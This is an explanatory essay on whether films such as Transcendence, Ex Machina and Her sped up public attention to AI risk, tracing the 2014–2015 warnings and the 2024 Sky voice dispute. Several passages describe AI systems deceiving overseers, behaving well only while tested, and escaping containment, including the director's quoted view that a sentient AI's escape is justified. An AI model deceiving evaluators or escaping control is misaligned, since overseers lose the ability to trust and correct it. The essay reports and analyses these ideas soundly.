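# Films and Television as Accelerants of Public Attention to AI Risk since 2014

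## What AI risk is and how a film could raise attention to it

Since 2014, films and television series about artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly come out near peaks of public worry about the technology, and politicians, scientists and journalists have cited them when discussing its dangers. AI refers to machines that do things that otherwise require a mind, such as recognising a face or answering a letter. AI risk is the possibility that these systems cause serious harm. That harm could be anything from an unfair decision about one person's loan to human extinction, so two people who worry about AI risk may have different things in mind. It is hard to say how much films contribute to worry about any of these harms, because a release and a rise in public anxiety can coincide for many reasons. The claim that a film sped up public attention to AI risk means that attention would have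 grown more slowly without it.

### Two families of concern

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts to inform governments, describes a loss of control in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need abilities such as deceiving their overseers and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because someone instructed them to or because training gave them goals their developers never intended. Someone would also have to deploy them where they had the access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while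 others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the idea in the early days of computing. A prominent recent version is a one-sentence statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

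Algorithmic harm is damage that automated systems already in use do to people. A standard example is face-recognition software that makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, who use the term "immediate risks", also include misinformation and deepfake pornography, which puts real people into realistic fake images.

People who worry about one family of AI risk have often been impatient with the other. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 existential risk was discussed in the White House and at 10 Downing Street, while the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the risks of today. They argued that the large, speculative danger crowds out smaller, better-documented ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as still contested,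 because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against this effect in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A film that draws official attention to rogue machines could therefore, in principle, draw it away from biased ones.

The division into two families is also a simplification, because some risks fit neither well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see how the rest of the group answered. The 272 experts were asked to pick, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal has not lost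 control of the AI, and the harm does not really come from a biased algorithm.

### Why the screen came first

Stories about thinking machines are nearly three thousand years old. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review the Royal Society produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, begins its history with the *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants with voices and intelligence. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rebel and destroy their masters. Such stories became most numerous after 1955, when researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence", and by then many were on screen.

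AI itself took much longer to become visible in daily life. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, was released at the end of 2022, and about three years later almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Before ChatGPT, most of the AI that affected people's lives was out of sight. The Royal Society (2017) cited systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or help emergency services respond to floods. A patient whose scan went through such a system had no reason to think they had encountered an artificial mind, though they had probably been watching artificial minds in films since childhood.

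Those films gave a lopsided picture. The easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it, so intelligent machines on screen tend to look like people. They also tend to escape human control. One analysis presented to the Royal Society's workshops searched a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, recurs in films about AI. The pattern is partly Western. The Royal Society's announcement of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the killer machine of *The Terminator* (1984) with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. These tendencies probably favour existential risk over algorithmic harm as a subject for drama, because a rebellion provides a plot, while a faulty score in a lender's database gives a director very little to film.

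### Attention, concern and support for action

Public attention is how much people search for, read, report and talk about a subject. Researchers can measure it. An attention peak is a period when searches, news stories or political statements about AI risk rise well above their usual level. Concern is how worried people are, which researchers usually measure with surveys. Support for action is willingness to back something specific, such as a petition or a law.

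A film can raise attention to AI risk without raising concern or support for regulation, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a thriller called *The Quiet Grid* opens one Friday, with a plot in which the software that runs a country's power stations decides to switch them off. Over the weekend, searches about AI and blackouts triple. Newspapers interview engineers, and a senator jokes about the film. A polling firm that asked about AI the week before repeats its questions and finds the same share of people very worried, because audiences enjoyed the film but saw it as just a thriller. Support for a law on AI in power stations has not changed either. A bleaker ending might have raised concern as well, but still not support for the law, if viewers left convinced that nobody could have stopped the machine.

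Hoes and Gilardi first asked people what harms AI could cause, but realised that the answers might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In later surveys they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and treated signing a petition as distinct from both. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) also separated perceived likelihood from concern in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, their survey of British filmgoers about *The Day After Tomorrow*. In that 2004 disaster film, global warming sets off a new ice age.

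The step from worry to action may be the hardest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs or mental health. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, so theirs is partly a campaigner's view. If they are right, a film about the end of humanity could get two weeks of heavy press coverage without leading to a campaign.

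A film is an accelerant if it makes public attention to AI risk rise sooner or higher than it otherwise would have, even if something else started the rise. A film can do this without making anyone more frightened or changing how anyone votes.

### Four routes from a release to public debate

The simplest way a film can raise attention to AI risk is by serving as a news hook, a current event that gives editors a reason to run a story now. Scientists who think AI is dangerous may have thought so for years, so editors have no new event to report. A film gives them a date and a photograph. When Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote about AI in *The Independent* in May 2014, the headline opened with the title of a film then in cinemas, *Transcendence*. A film can serve as a hook even if it is bad, and it may do so before anyone can buy a ticket. *The Day After Tomorrow* set off an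 intense media storm before it reached cinemas, according to *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

Such coverage might affect the public through agenda-setting, the media's influence on which subjects people think important, as distinct from what they think about them. The classic test is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw. During the American presidential campaign of 1968, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on. They then measured how much prominence the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts serving those voters gave to each issue. The two had a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw warned that this was consistent with the media causing the voters' priorities but did not prove it. *The Agenda-Setting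 Role of the Mass Media*, a later paper by McCombs, describes the cues that readers and viewers pick up, such as a lead story, a large headline or the time a broadcast spends on an item. The theory concerns news, so it applies to a film mainly through the coverage that its release provokes. It predicts that this coverage would lead more people to call AI an important issue, but makes no prediction about whether they would fear it.

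A film can also supply words and images that people keep using long after it leaves cinemas. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for Good Authority, say that campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to interest the public in a complicated subject, while supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with ideas from popular culture. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular culture had polarised views of AI. One of them said that vivid stories about superintelligence are very easy to talk about, but that this is not evidence that the greatest risk lies there. Borrowed images can also make a risk seem unserious by associating it with entertainment. Because people may start using an image years after a film's release, a chart of headlines from the release month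 may not show this effect.

A film can also persuade people directly, so that they come out believing something they did not believe before. The long-term version of this idea is cultivation, the hypothesis that long exposure to screen stories slowly shapes beliefs about the real world. George Gerbner and four colleagues, who developed it through decades of research on American television, explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They compare heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age, education and so on, and look for differences in how the two groups picture society. They study "long-term exposure to the entire system of messages" and deliberately set aside the influence of any single programme. Cultivation might thus help to explain why audiences in 2014 were ready to find a hostile machine believable, after decades of seeing such machines on screen,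 but it is not suited to testing whether one film frightened people in its opening week.

Evidence of persuasion may also reflect a selection effect, in which viewers already differed from non-viewers before watching anything. Carpenter and Young found more opposition to autonomous weapons among people who had seen a lot of science fiction, but no significant effect of "killer robot" language on the general population. The science fiction viewers may already have been more inclined to oppose such weapons.

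The last route is through a single powerful viewer, such as a president, a minister or the head of a large company. Someone who can order a review or sign a decree watches a film, is disturbed by it, and asks staff about it. Ticket sales and opinion polls would not capture this effect, so the evidence has to come from people who witnessed it. Both the politician and the studio can benefit from a good anecdote, and even a truthful witness may not know whether the decision was already under way.

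### Three readings of the same coincidence

A film that appears near a peak in attention may or may not have caused it. The case that it did is strongest when attention was flat beforehand, rose after the trailer or the premiere, and rose in articles and speeches that mention the film.

Public attention to AI can also influence films and their coverage. A feature film usually takes years to make, so a peak in attention in June seldom explains why a film about AI comes out in July. But an earlier peak can explain why a studio bought the script, and the current one can explain why the marketing emphasizes the film's warning. When AI is already front-page news, editors will also commission essays about AI films that they would otherwise leave to reviewers.

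Some other event could also have caused both the film's popularity and the attention to AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses similar reasoning to answer critics who argued that talk of existential risk drives up excitement about AI and investment in it. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT brought in the interest and the money, and the worry about existential risk followed. The same reasoning applies to films, because a striking new product can send reporters to AI researchers and audiences to AI films in the same week, with neither group influencing the other. Chance may also explain some cases, since there have been enough films and news stories about AI for some to coincide.

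These readings can be partly true at the same time. A film that gets coverage because public attention to AI risk is already at a peak may still prolong that peak, which would be enough to make the film an accelerant.

Telling them apart comes down to a handful of questions, the same for every film or series:

- When did it come out, and had attention already begun to rise? A film cannot have started a rise that was under way before its publicity began.
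- How many people saw it? A tiny audience all but rules out mass persuasion, though a news hook or one powerful viewer remains possible.
- Who cited it, and where? A minister who brings it up in a debate on a bill is better evidence than a critic who calls it timely.
- What else happened that month? Product launches, open letters, accidents and new laws all compete with the film as explanations.
- What effect has anyone documented? This could be a survey from before and after the release, a record of searches or an official's own account. Where nobody took a measurement, the film may have had an effect all the same, but there is no way to tell how large it was.

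## Transcendence and the warnings of Hawking and Musk, 2014–2015

Warner Bros. released *Transcendence* in American cinemas on 18 April 2014. That weekend the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists opened an article about the dangers of AI with a reference to the film. Over the next nine months Hawking gave another warning, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave several, and an open letter called for research to keep AI safe. The film gave the first article its opening and perhaps helped get it published, but a book and a handful of small research institutes did more to prompt the later warnings.

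### The film and its failure

In *Transcendence*, Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher. Anti-technology terrorists shoot him with a radioactive bullet, and before he dies, his wife Evelyn copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The uploaded Will builds a research town in the desert, where he learns to heal the sick and to control the people he heals. Tiny machines he invented spread on the wind and begin to clean up the planet. The government, now working with the terrorists, sends Evelyn to him with a computer virus. He accepts it, both of them die, and the internet shuts down worldwide.

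*Transcendence* is an ambiguous warning because its machine does a great deal of good. Baum (2014), a specialist in global catastrophes, concluded in *Film Review* that the characters were wrong to destroy the machine if the internet was never coming back.

According to TheWrap's *Alcon Entertainment ‘Got Its Ass Kicked,’ Stands to Lose $30 Million*, the production company Alcon put the film's net budget at $100.8 million, and American marketing cost another $30 million to $40 million. The opening weekend brought in $10.9 million. Alcon expected to lose at least $30 million, while people in film finance guessed $50 million or more. The film grossed $23 million in North America, which at about eight dollars a ticket means fewer than three million admissions. Only 19 percent of the reviews collected by the review site Rotten Tomatoes were favourable.

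So few people saw *Transcendence* that it can hardly have changed American opinion about AI by itself. It could still serve as a news hook, because readers only had to recognise the title, and the marketing had already made it familiar.

### One article, two printings

Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) first published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* in the Huffington Post, an American news site. They noted that *Transcendence* was opening that weekend and granted that it was tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, but wrote that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Hawking was by far the most famous of the four. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, was the only computer scientist and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute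 of Technology, and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize.

Their argument depends little on the film. They treat self-driving cars and voice assistants such as Siri as early results of a heavily funded technological race, with much more to come. The gains could include an end to war, disease and poverty. But armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and AI might later disrupt the economy as well as enrich it. In the longer run, they argue, no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. A machine cleverer than people could repeatedly improve its own design, as Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. Such a machine might outwit financial markets and manipulate political leaders. They conclude that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

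The authors then imagine that an alien civilisation announces it will arrive in a few decades. They argue that humanity would not just tell the visitors to call when they got here, yet was treating AI in roughly that way, because hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. After the opening, they mention the film only once, to say that Depp's character has his own word for runaway self-improvement and that the real process might go differently.

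The article shows at most that such a machine is possible. It gives no probability and no date, so the case for preparing early depends on how much is at stake. Even some readers who already shared the worry thought the article relied mainly on its authors' authority.

On 1 May The Independent, a British national newspaper, ran nearly the same text as Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Huffington Post's headline had only alluded to the film with a pun. The Independent's headline began with Hawking's name and presented the rest as a quotation from him, although the words appear nowhere in the article. The text differs in small ways. The film is now "playing in cinemas", the worst mistake "ever" is now the worst "in history", and the aliens send a message instead of a text message. The institutes are no longer described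 as "small", and one of them, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is now named correctly. The Independent's version also omits a reminder that the problem does not belong only to "scientists, industrialists and generals".

The Atlantic said at the time that the first printing had drawn little notice. Some who shared the article already had a stake in its subject. CSER announced it under its original title and noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were CSER advisers. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group mentioned in the article, quoted the Huffington Post wording on its news page. A blogger copied most of the text on 22 April, and another reposted all of it a month later as *Beware of Super Machines* (2014).

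Publications with no such stake picked up the second printing, including TechRadar (*Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*), Electronic Design (*Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*) and The Christian Post (*Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'*). All three named Hawking in the headline, but only The Christian Post also named the film there. The writer at Electronic Design had not seen it. TechRadar asserted that the film had got Hawking thinking, though the article does not state that he had watched it. TechRadar also left out the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons and the economic upheaval, but kept the self-improving machine.

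Both printings opened with *Transcendence*, so the film alone cannot explain why the second seems to have spread more widely. The most likely reason is Hawking's name in the headline, judging by the headlines that followed, but other things had changed too. The Independent, a national newspaper in Hawking's own country, had taken up the piece, the film had just reached British cinemas, and the text had been in circulation for nearly two weeks. The paper put the film's title in a headline even though the film had already failed in America, after what The Independent called a "disastrous opening weekend".

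Russell later gave the film a larger part in the article's origin. When the writer Martin Ford asked him in *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell* how the article came about, he said National Public Radio had called him in Paris to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, which he had not seen. He watched it during a stopover in Boston and shrank into his seat when a terrorist in the film shot a Berkeley professor of AI. "So anyway, we wrote an article," he said. The article was, on the surface, a review of the film.

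The dates make this account hard to accept as it stands, because the article was online within two days of the film's general release. Russell also published a review of *Transcendence* in the Huffington Post on 29 April, and he may have confused the two pieces. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*, an interview from the same spring, credits Tegmark with having "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the four institutes named in the article, and his co-authors sat on its scientific advisory board. It looks as though Tegmark and his co-authors anticipated the film and used it to promote a cause they already held.

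The radio interview is a clearer example of the film serving as a news hook. On 9 May, Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), part of a national radio series in which scientists review films, gave nearly 27 minutes to Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. The World published a written version, *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014), ten days later. Both men thought the copying of Caster's brain was absurd, and Koch noted that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. But they took the danger behind the story seriously. Koch said that successful AI risked becoming "an existential threat to human society", and Russell added that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were now worrying in private.

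### The warnings that followed

The later warnings came from some of the same people, but films played a smaller part in them. The table lists them alongside the big film releases of 2015, with American opening dates.

| Date | Warning or release | Film mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Article by Hawking and colleagues, printed twice | *Transcendence*, by the authors |
| June 2014 | Musk on the business channel CNBC | *The Terminator*, by Musk |
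| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Not a response to a film |
| August 2014 | Musk's posts on Twitter | None by Musk |
| October 2014 | Musk on self-improving machines | None in his warning; three by a reporter |
| December 2014 | Hawking on the BBC | None in his warning |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | None |
| 6 March 2015 | *Chappie* | |
| 1 May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | |
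| 1 July 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* | |

Musk appears briefly in *Transcendence* as himself, in the audience at a conference. Yet when CNBC's interviewers asked him in June what was dangerous about AI, he cited an older film. "There have been movies about this, you know, like 'Terminator,'" he said, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One interviewer began to object to the comparison, then dropped it and asked what anyone could do about the danger. The forum discussion includes a complaint that Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, is not a reasonable picture of what might go wrong, and a defence of Musk on the grounds that people often find a new idea more easily when they start from something familiar but inaccurate.

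*Superintelligence* came out in Britain the following month. Bostrom, a philosopher, was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book is about what would happen if machines surpassed people in general intelligence. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, another book on how AI might end human life. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported these posts in October and also mentioned his *Terminator* remark from June, so it still linked Musk's warnings to the film after he had turned to recommending books.

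When Musk spoke about AI that October, Fortune's report also opened with films. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) began with HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then Skynet, then the machines of *The Matrix*. Musk himself used more technical terms, including "recursive self-improvement", in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself, and a harmful "utility function", the formal description of what a machine is trying to achieve. His example was a program that sets out to eliminate spam and concludes that the surest way is to eliminate people. Unlike screen robots, which tend to turn against their instructions, this program is following them, much like the AI in Bostrom's well-known thought experiment that wrecks the world to make paperclips. Later that month, at MIT, Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, an image that owes more to horror stories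 than to science fiction.

Hawking gave his second warning on 2 December, when a BBC reporter asked about his new communication software, which used a basic form of AI to predict his words. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". No film prompted this warning either. *The Theory of Everything*, a drama about his life, had opened in America in November and may have helped to keep him in the news, but it is not about AI.

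The open letter of January 2015 was milder. Russell drafted it, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, and thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for Musk-funded grants to do this research.

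All this happened before the big films of 2015 reached cinemas. In *Chappie*, a police robot becomes conscious; in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a peacekeeping program decides to wipe out humanity; and in *Terminator Genisys*, Skynet returns disguised as a popular operating system. *Ex Machina*, a smaller film about a humanoid robot, opened in Britain in January 2015, after the letter appeared. The studios released the first trailers for the three larger films between late October and early December 2014, so their publicity overlapped with the later warnings but began too late to explain Musk's posts in August. *Age of Ultron* took about $1.4 billion worldwide, more than thirteen times as much as *Transcendence*. If box office decided which films scientists used to raise the alarm, *Age of Ultron* should have been more useful to them.

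### What set the warnings off

Russell was arguing for work on AI risk seven weeks before *Transcendence* opened. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by a charity evaluator, lists him as a member of CSER's advisory board. Russell thought the case for postponing the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because many parts of AI were advancing quickly and companies had strong reasons to push further. He said colleagues still avoided it because the idea had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of researchers who usually lacked strong technical credentials, and some people therefore did not take it seriously. The April article opened by using a science fiction film to confront this prejudice.

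The notes also record Russell's suggestion that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two together working out a technical framework, which might then attract government money. Ten months later the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting in Puerto Rico, and it published the open letter within days. This sequence therefore connects the institutes to the letter without involving a film.

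Musk's interest also predated the film's release. He told CNBC that he had invested in the AI company DeepMind before Google acquired it in January 2014, and that he did so to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money.

Commentators at the time gave Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more credit than any film. Edge's *The Myth Of AI* observed that the subject was "back on the table" and that the book was partly informing the conversation. It also recalled earlier alarms by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and the astronomer Martin Rees a few years later. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reported that Musk and Bill Gates had both promoted the book. It suggested that the book had "struck a nerve" because AI had recently made striking advances. Those advances are a rival explanation for everything in this chronology, including reporters' interest.

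*Superintelligence* cannot have started the warnings, because it did not go on sale until July, after Hawking and colleagues had published theirs in April and Musk had spoken on CNBC in June. It probably mattered more afterwards, when it gave Musk a book to recommend and a way to describe the danger without relying on Skynet. The institutes are a more plausible common source. Bostrom ran one, Tegmark had co-founded another, and Russell and Hawking advised two of them.

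*Transcendence* may still have influenced audiences in less visible ways. Baum argued that people tend to underestimate disasters that have never happened because they struggle to imagine them, and that films like *Transcendence* could help if they conveyed the risks accurately. He offered no data on people who had seen the film.

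## Ex Machina and Her: two films that later AI stories kept citing

People still bring up *Her* and *Ex Machina* whenever a machine seems charming or devious, though both films had relatively small audiences. Spike Jonze's *Her* opened in American cinemas in December 2013, cost $23 million and took $48.3 million worldwide. Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* opened in Britain on 21 January 2015 and in America on 10 April, cost $15 million and took $38.3 million. Together they earned about a sixteenth of what *Avengers: Age of Ultron* did. They did better with critics and awards juries. *Her* won the Academy Award for best original screenplay and had four other nominations. *Ex Machina* won for its visual effects and was nominated for Garland's script.

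### A prisoner and a companion

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava has a woman's face and lives behind locked doors. She can cause power cuts that blind Nathan's cameras, and during one of them she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb discovers that Nathan plans to wipe her memory and agrees to help her escape. Nathan then reveals that the real experiment was to see whether Ava could use Caleb to get out, and that he picked Caleb for his emotional profile. Ava does use Caleb to escape, killing Nathan with another robot's help and leaving Caleb locked in the house.

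The plot most closely resembles the real research problem of deception under testing. Developers test an AI model before releasing it, and a model that detects the test might behave well only until it ends. Caleb can't infer Ava's aims from her warmth towards him, because she would act the same way until the doors opened whether she loved him or only needed him to open them.

Other parts of the story have no good counterpart in current AI. Ava is a single being who escapes by walking out to a helicopter, and Caleb has a week to test her. A current AI model is software, so its developers can run the same test thousands of times and change one detail at a time. Garland gives Ava a motive that any prisoner would share, whereas researchers have to find out whether a real model has anything like a motive. Ava also relies heavily on her face and body, which a chatbot lacks.

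In *Her*, a lonely man named Theodore installs an operating system that names itself Samantha, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, and they fall in love. Samantha keeps learning, and Theodore finds out that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and loves hundreds of them. Eventually she and the other operating systems leave for an existence where people cannot follow. Humans lose control of the machines in this story, but the only harm the machines do is the hurt they cause by leaving.

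The relationship in *Her* resembles those studied in research on emotional reliance, which means depending on a machine for company or comfort. But Samantha's feelings are genuine within the story, and she decides when to leave. The company behind a commercial chatbot may profit from users' attachment and can change or withdraw the product overnight. The firm that sells Samantha hardly appears in the film, so *Her* offers little guidance on what such a firm owes attached customers.

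### What Garland had in mind

Jonze got the idea for *Her* in the early 2000s from an article about a website where visitors could exchange messages with a chatbot, and he treated the film mainly as a love story. Garland's *Ex Machina* began with an argument with a friend who knew a lot about neuroscience and agreed with the physicist Roger Penrose that machines could never be conscious. Garland explained in a Scientific American interview, *The Inner Lives of Robots*, that he instinctively disliked this view and started reading to keep up. He got the idea for the film while reading a book by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, who expected a physical account of consciousness to succeed.

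Garland regretted not having the science of his earlier film *Sunshine* checked, so this time he sent the script to Shanahan and others. One of them objected to his use of the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person without knowing which is which. The test would not work because Caleb can see that Ava is a robot. Garland added a speech explaining that Ava would easily pass a Turing test and that Caleb's task goes beyond it. The geneticist and writer Adam Rutherford also advised him.

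Garland considered it a fact that AI was potentially dangerous, and he put a parallel with the atomic bomb into the film, but he did not intend a general alarm about AI. He rather liked nuclear power and felt much the same about AI. He could imagine a machine sharing out drugs in the British National Health Service more fairly than politicians do. When the interviewer suggested that the film's message was that people could not control such machines, Garland disagreed and said they should not try, because a sentient machine would have rights. For the same reason, he was uneasy about the open letter of January 2015, whose signatories wanted AI systems to do what people want. He thought that was fine "provided they're not self-aware".

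A safety researcher can see the ending of Ex Machina as a failure of containment, while the film's director saw it as closer to a justified escape. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that he sided with the robots after a screening at the South by Southwest festival in Texas.

Garland also suspected that so many AI films were appearing at once because of anxiety about surveillance, and that they had nothing to do with AI. Nathan builds Ava's mind from data that his company gathers through people's phones, and one potential backer doubted that audiences would believe a phone could collect it. Then Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. If Garland was right, the films and public unease had a common cause. Shooting began in July 2013, nine months before Hawking and his colleagues published their article, so their warning cannot have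 inspired the film.

### How researchers received *Ex Machina*

Scientists who wrote about the film in 2015 mostly discussed consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reviewed it for New Scientist on the day of its British release and later reposted the review as NeuroBanter's *Ex Machina* (2015). He admired nearly everything about the film, above all the idea that Caleb's task is really "a test of the human, not of the machine", because what counts is whether Ava can make him feel that she is conscious. Seth touched on danger only briefly, comparing her to the Golem, the creature of Jewish folklore that could serve people or turn on them. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, ran a cooler review. Its writer thought Garland had given up serious argument for drama, which made the threat from AI predictable.

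Shanahan told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that his book had influenced the film far more than his advice on the script, which led to only a few tiny changes. He played a larger role in the publicity, joining panel discussions after screenings and giving numerous interviews about AI. Reporters used the film to ask about the previous year's warnings. *Ex Machina* brought AI risk into The Sunday Post, a popular Scottish newspaper, whose interviewer asked how long humanity had left if Hawking was correct. Shanahan made the risk sound less urgent, replying, "I think a good long while." He saw no real prospect of anything like Ava within about ten years, but quite a good chance of human-level intelligence within a hundred, and he thought it was up to researchers and companies whether it would be friendly.

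AI researchers gave fuller verdicts two years later in Scientific American's *Ghost in the Sell* (2017), for which eleven experts named the films that had come closest to getting AI right. Four praised *Her*, at least faintly. Only Stuart Russell, who had written the 2014 article with Hawking, chose *Ex Machina* as a favourite. He thought it conveyed how hard it would be to control a machine that can easily outwit people and whose objectives conflict with theirs. He also thought it gave a good reason not to build robots that look human. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, found *Ex Machina* beautiful but "completely wrong" about AI, and saw no major mistakes in *Her*.

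Their disagreement about the film reflects their disagreement about the danger, since LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. A commenter in Slashdot's July 2015 discussion *Which Movies Get Artificial Intelligence Right?* had already argued that experts who grade films are only picking the ones that match their own expectations of a technology nobody has built.

LeCun added that the technology in *Her* was still extremely far off. The poker researcher Tuomas Sandholm was less sure about part of it, noting that lonely people in China were already turning to chatbots.

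### One word from Sam Altman

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, interpret facial expressions and sing on request. In the demonstration, the assistant flirted with OpenAI's employees in a female voice called Sky, and observers quickly compared it to Johansson's Samantha in *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on X. The year before, he had called *Her* his favourite film about AI and praised it as prophetic.

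The public did not know that Altman had twice tried to hire Johansson. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) later gave dates for both attempts. On 11 September 2023 he spoke to her about becoming ChatGPT's sixth voice, and a week later she declined through her agent. On 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, he contacted her team to ask whether she might reconsider. Johansson said this second approach came two days before the demonstration, and that the product was out before they could talk.

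Johansson's lawyers then wrote to OpenAI twice, asking exactly how it had made the Sky voice. The company paused Sky on 19 May. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) reported that some developers were unhappy to lose it.

Johansson released a statement the next evening, which Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) covered. She said her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers, and she took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. According to her, he had said her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about AI. She called for transparency from OpenAI and for laws to protect people's rights. Altman answered that the company had cast Sky's actor before approaching Johansson and had never intended a resemblance. He apologised for not communicating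 better.

### Copy or coincidence

By OpenAI's account, its casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions within a week. They shortlisted 14, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco that summer. OpenAI added their voices to ChatGPT on 25 September, so Sky, one of the five, had been publicly available for more than seven months before the dispute began.

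The Washington Post largely confirmed this story using documents, recordings and interviews, in an article The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flyer specified a warm, engaging and charismatic voice, not a copy of Johansson's. The actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. In brief recordings of her first voice test, the actor already sounded identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, made the final choice and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting period. The actor, who stayed anonymous, said the backlash felt personal because this was how she spoke.

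Sky did sound like Johansson, though. National Public Radio asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses, and Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports the results. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, so about a dozen actresses were at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as better matches. Sky's voice was slightly higher and more expressive, and Johansson's was a little breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the study, called the voices "similar but likely not identical". The expert in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) concluded that Sky was not Johansson.

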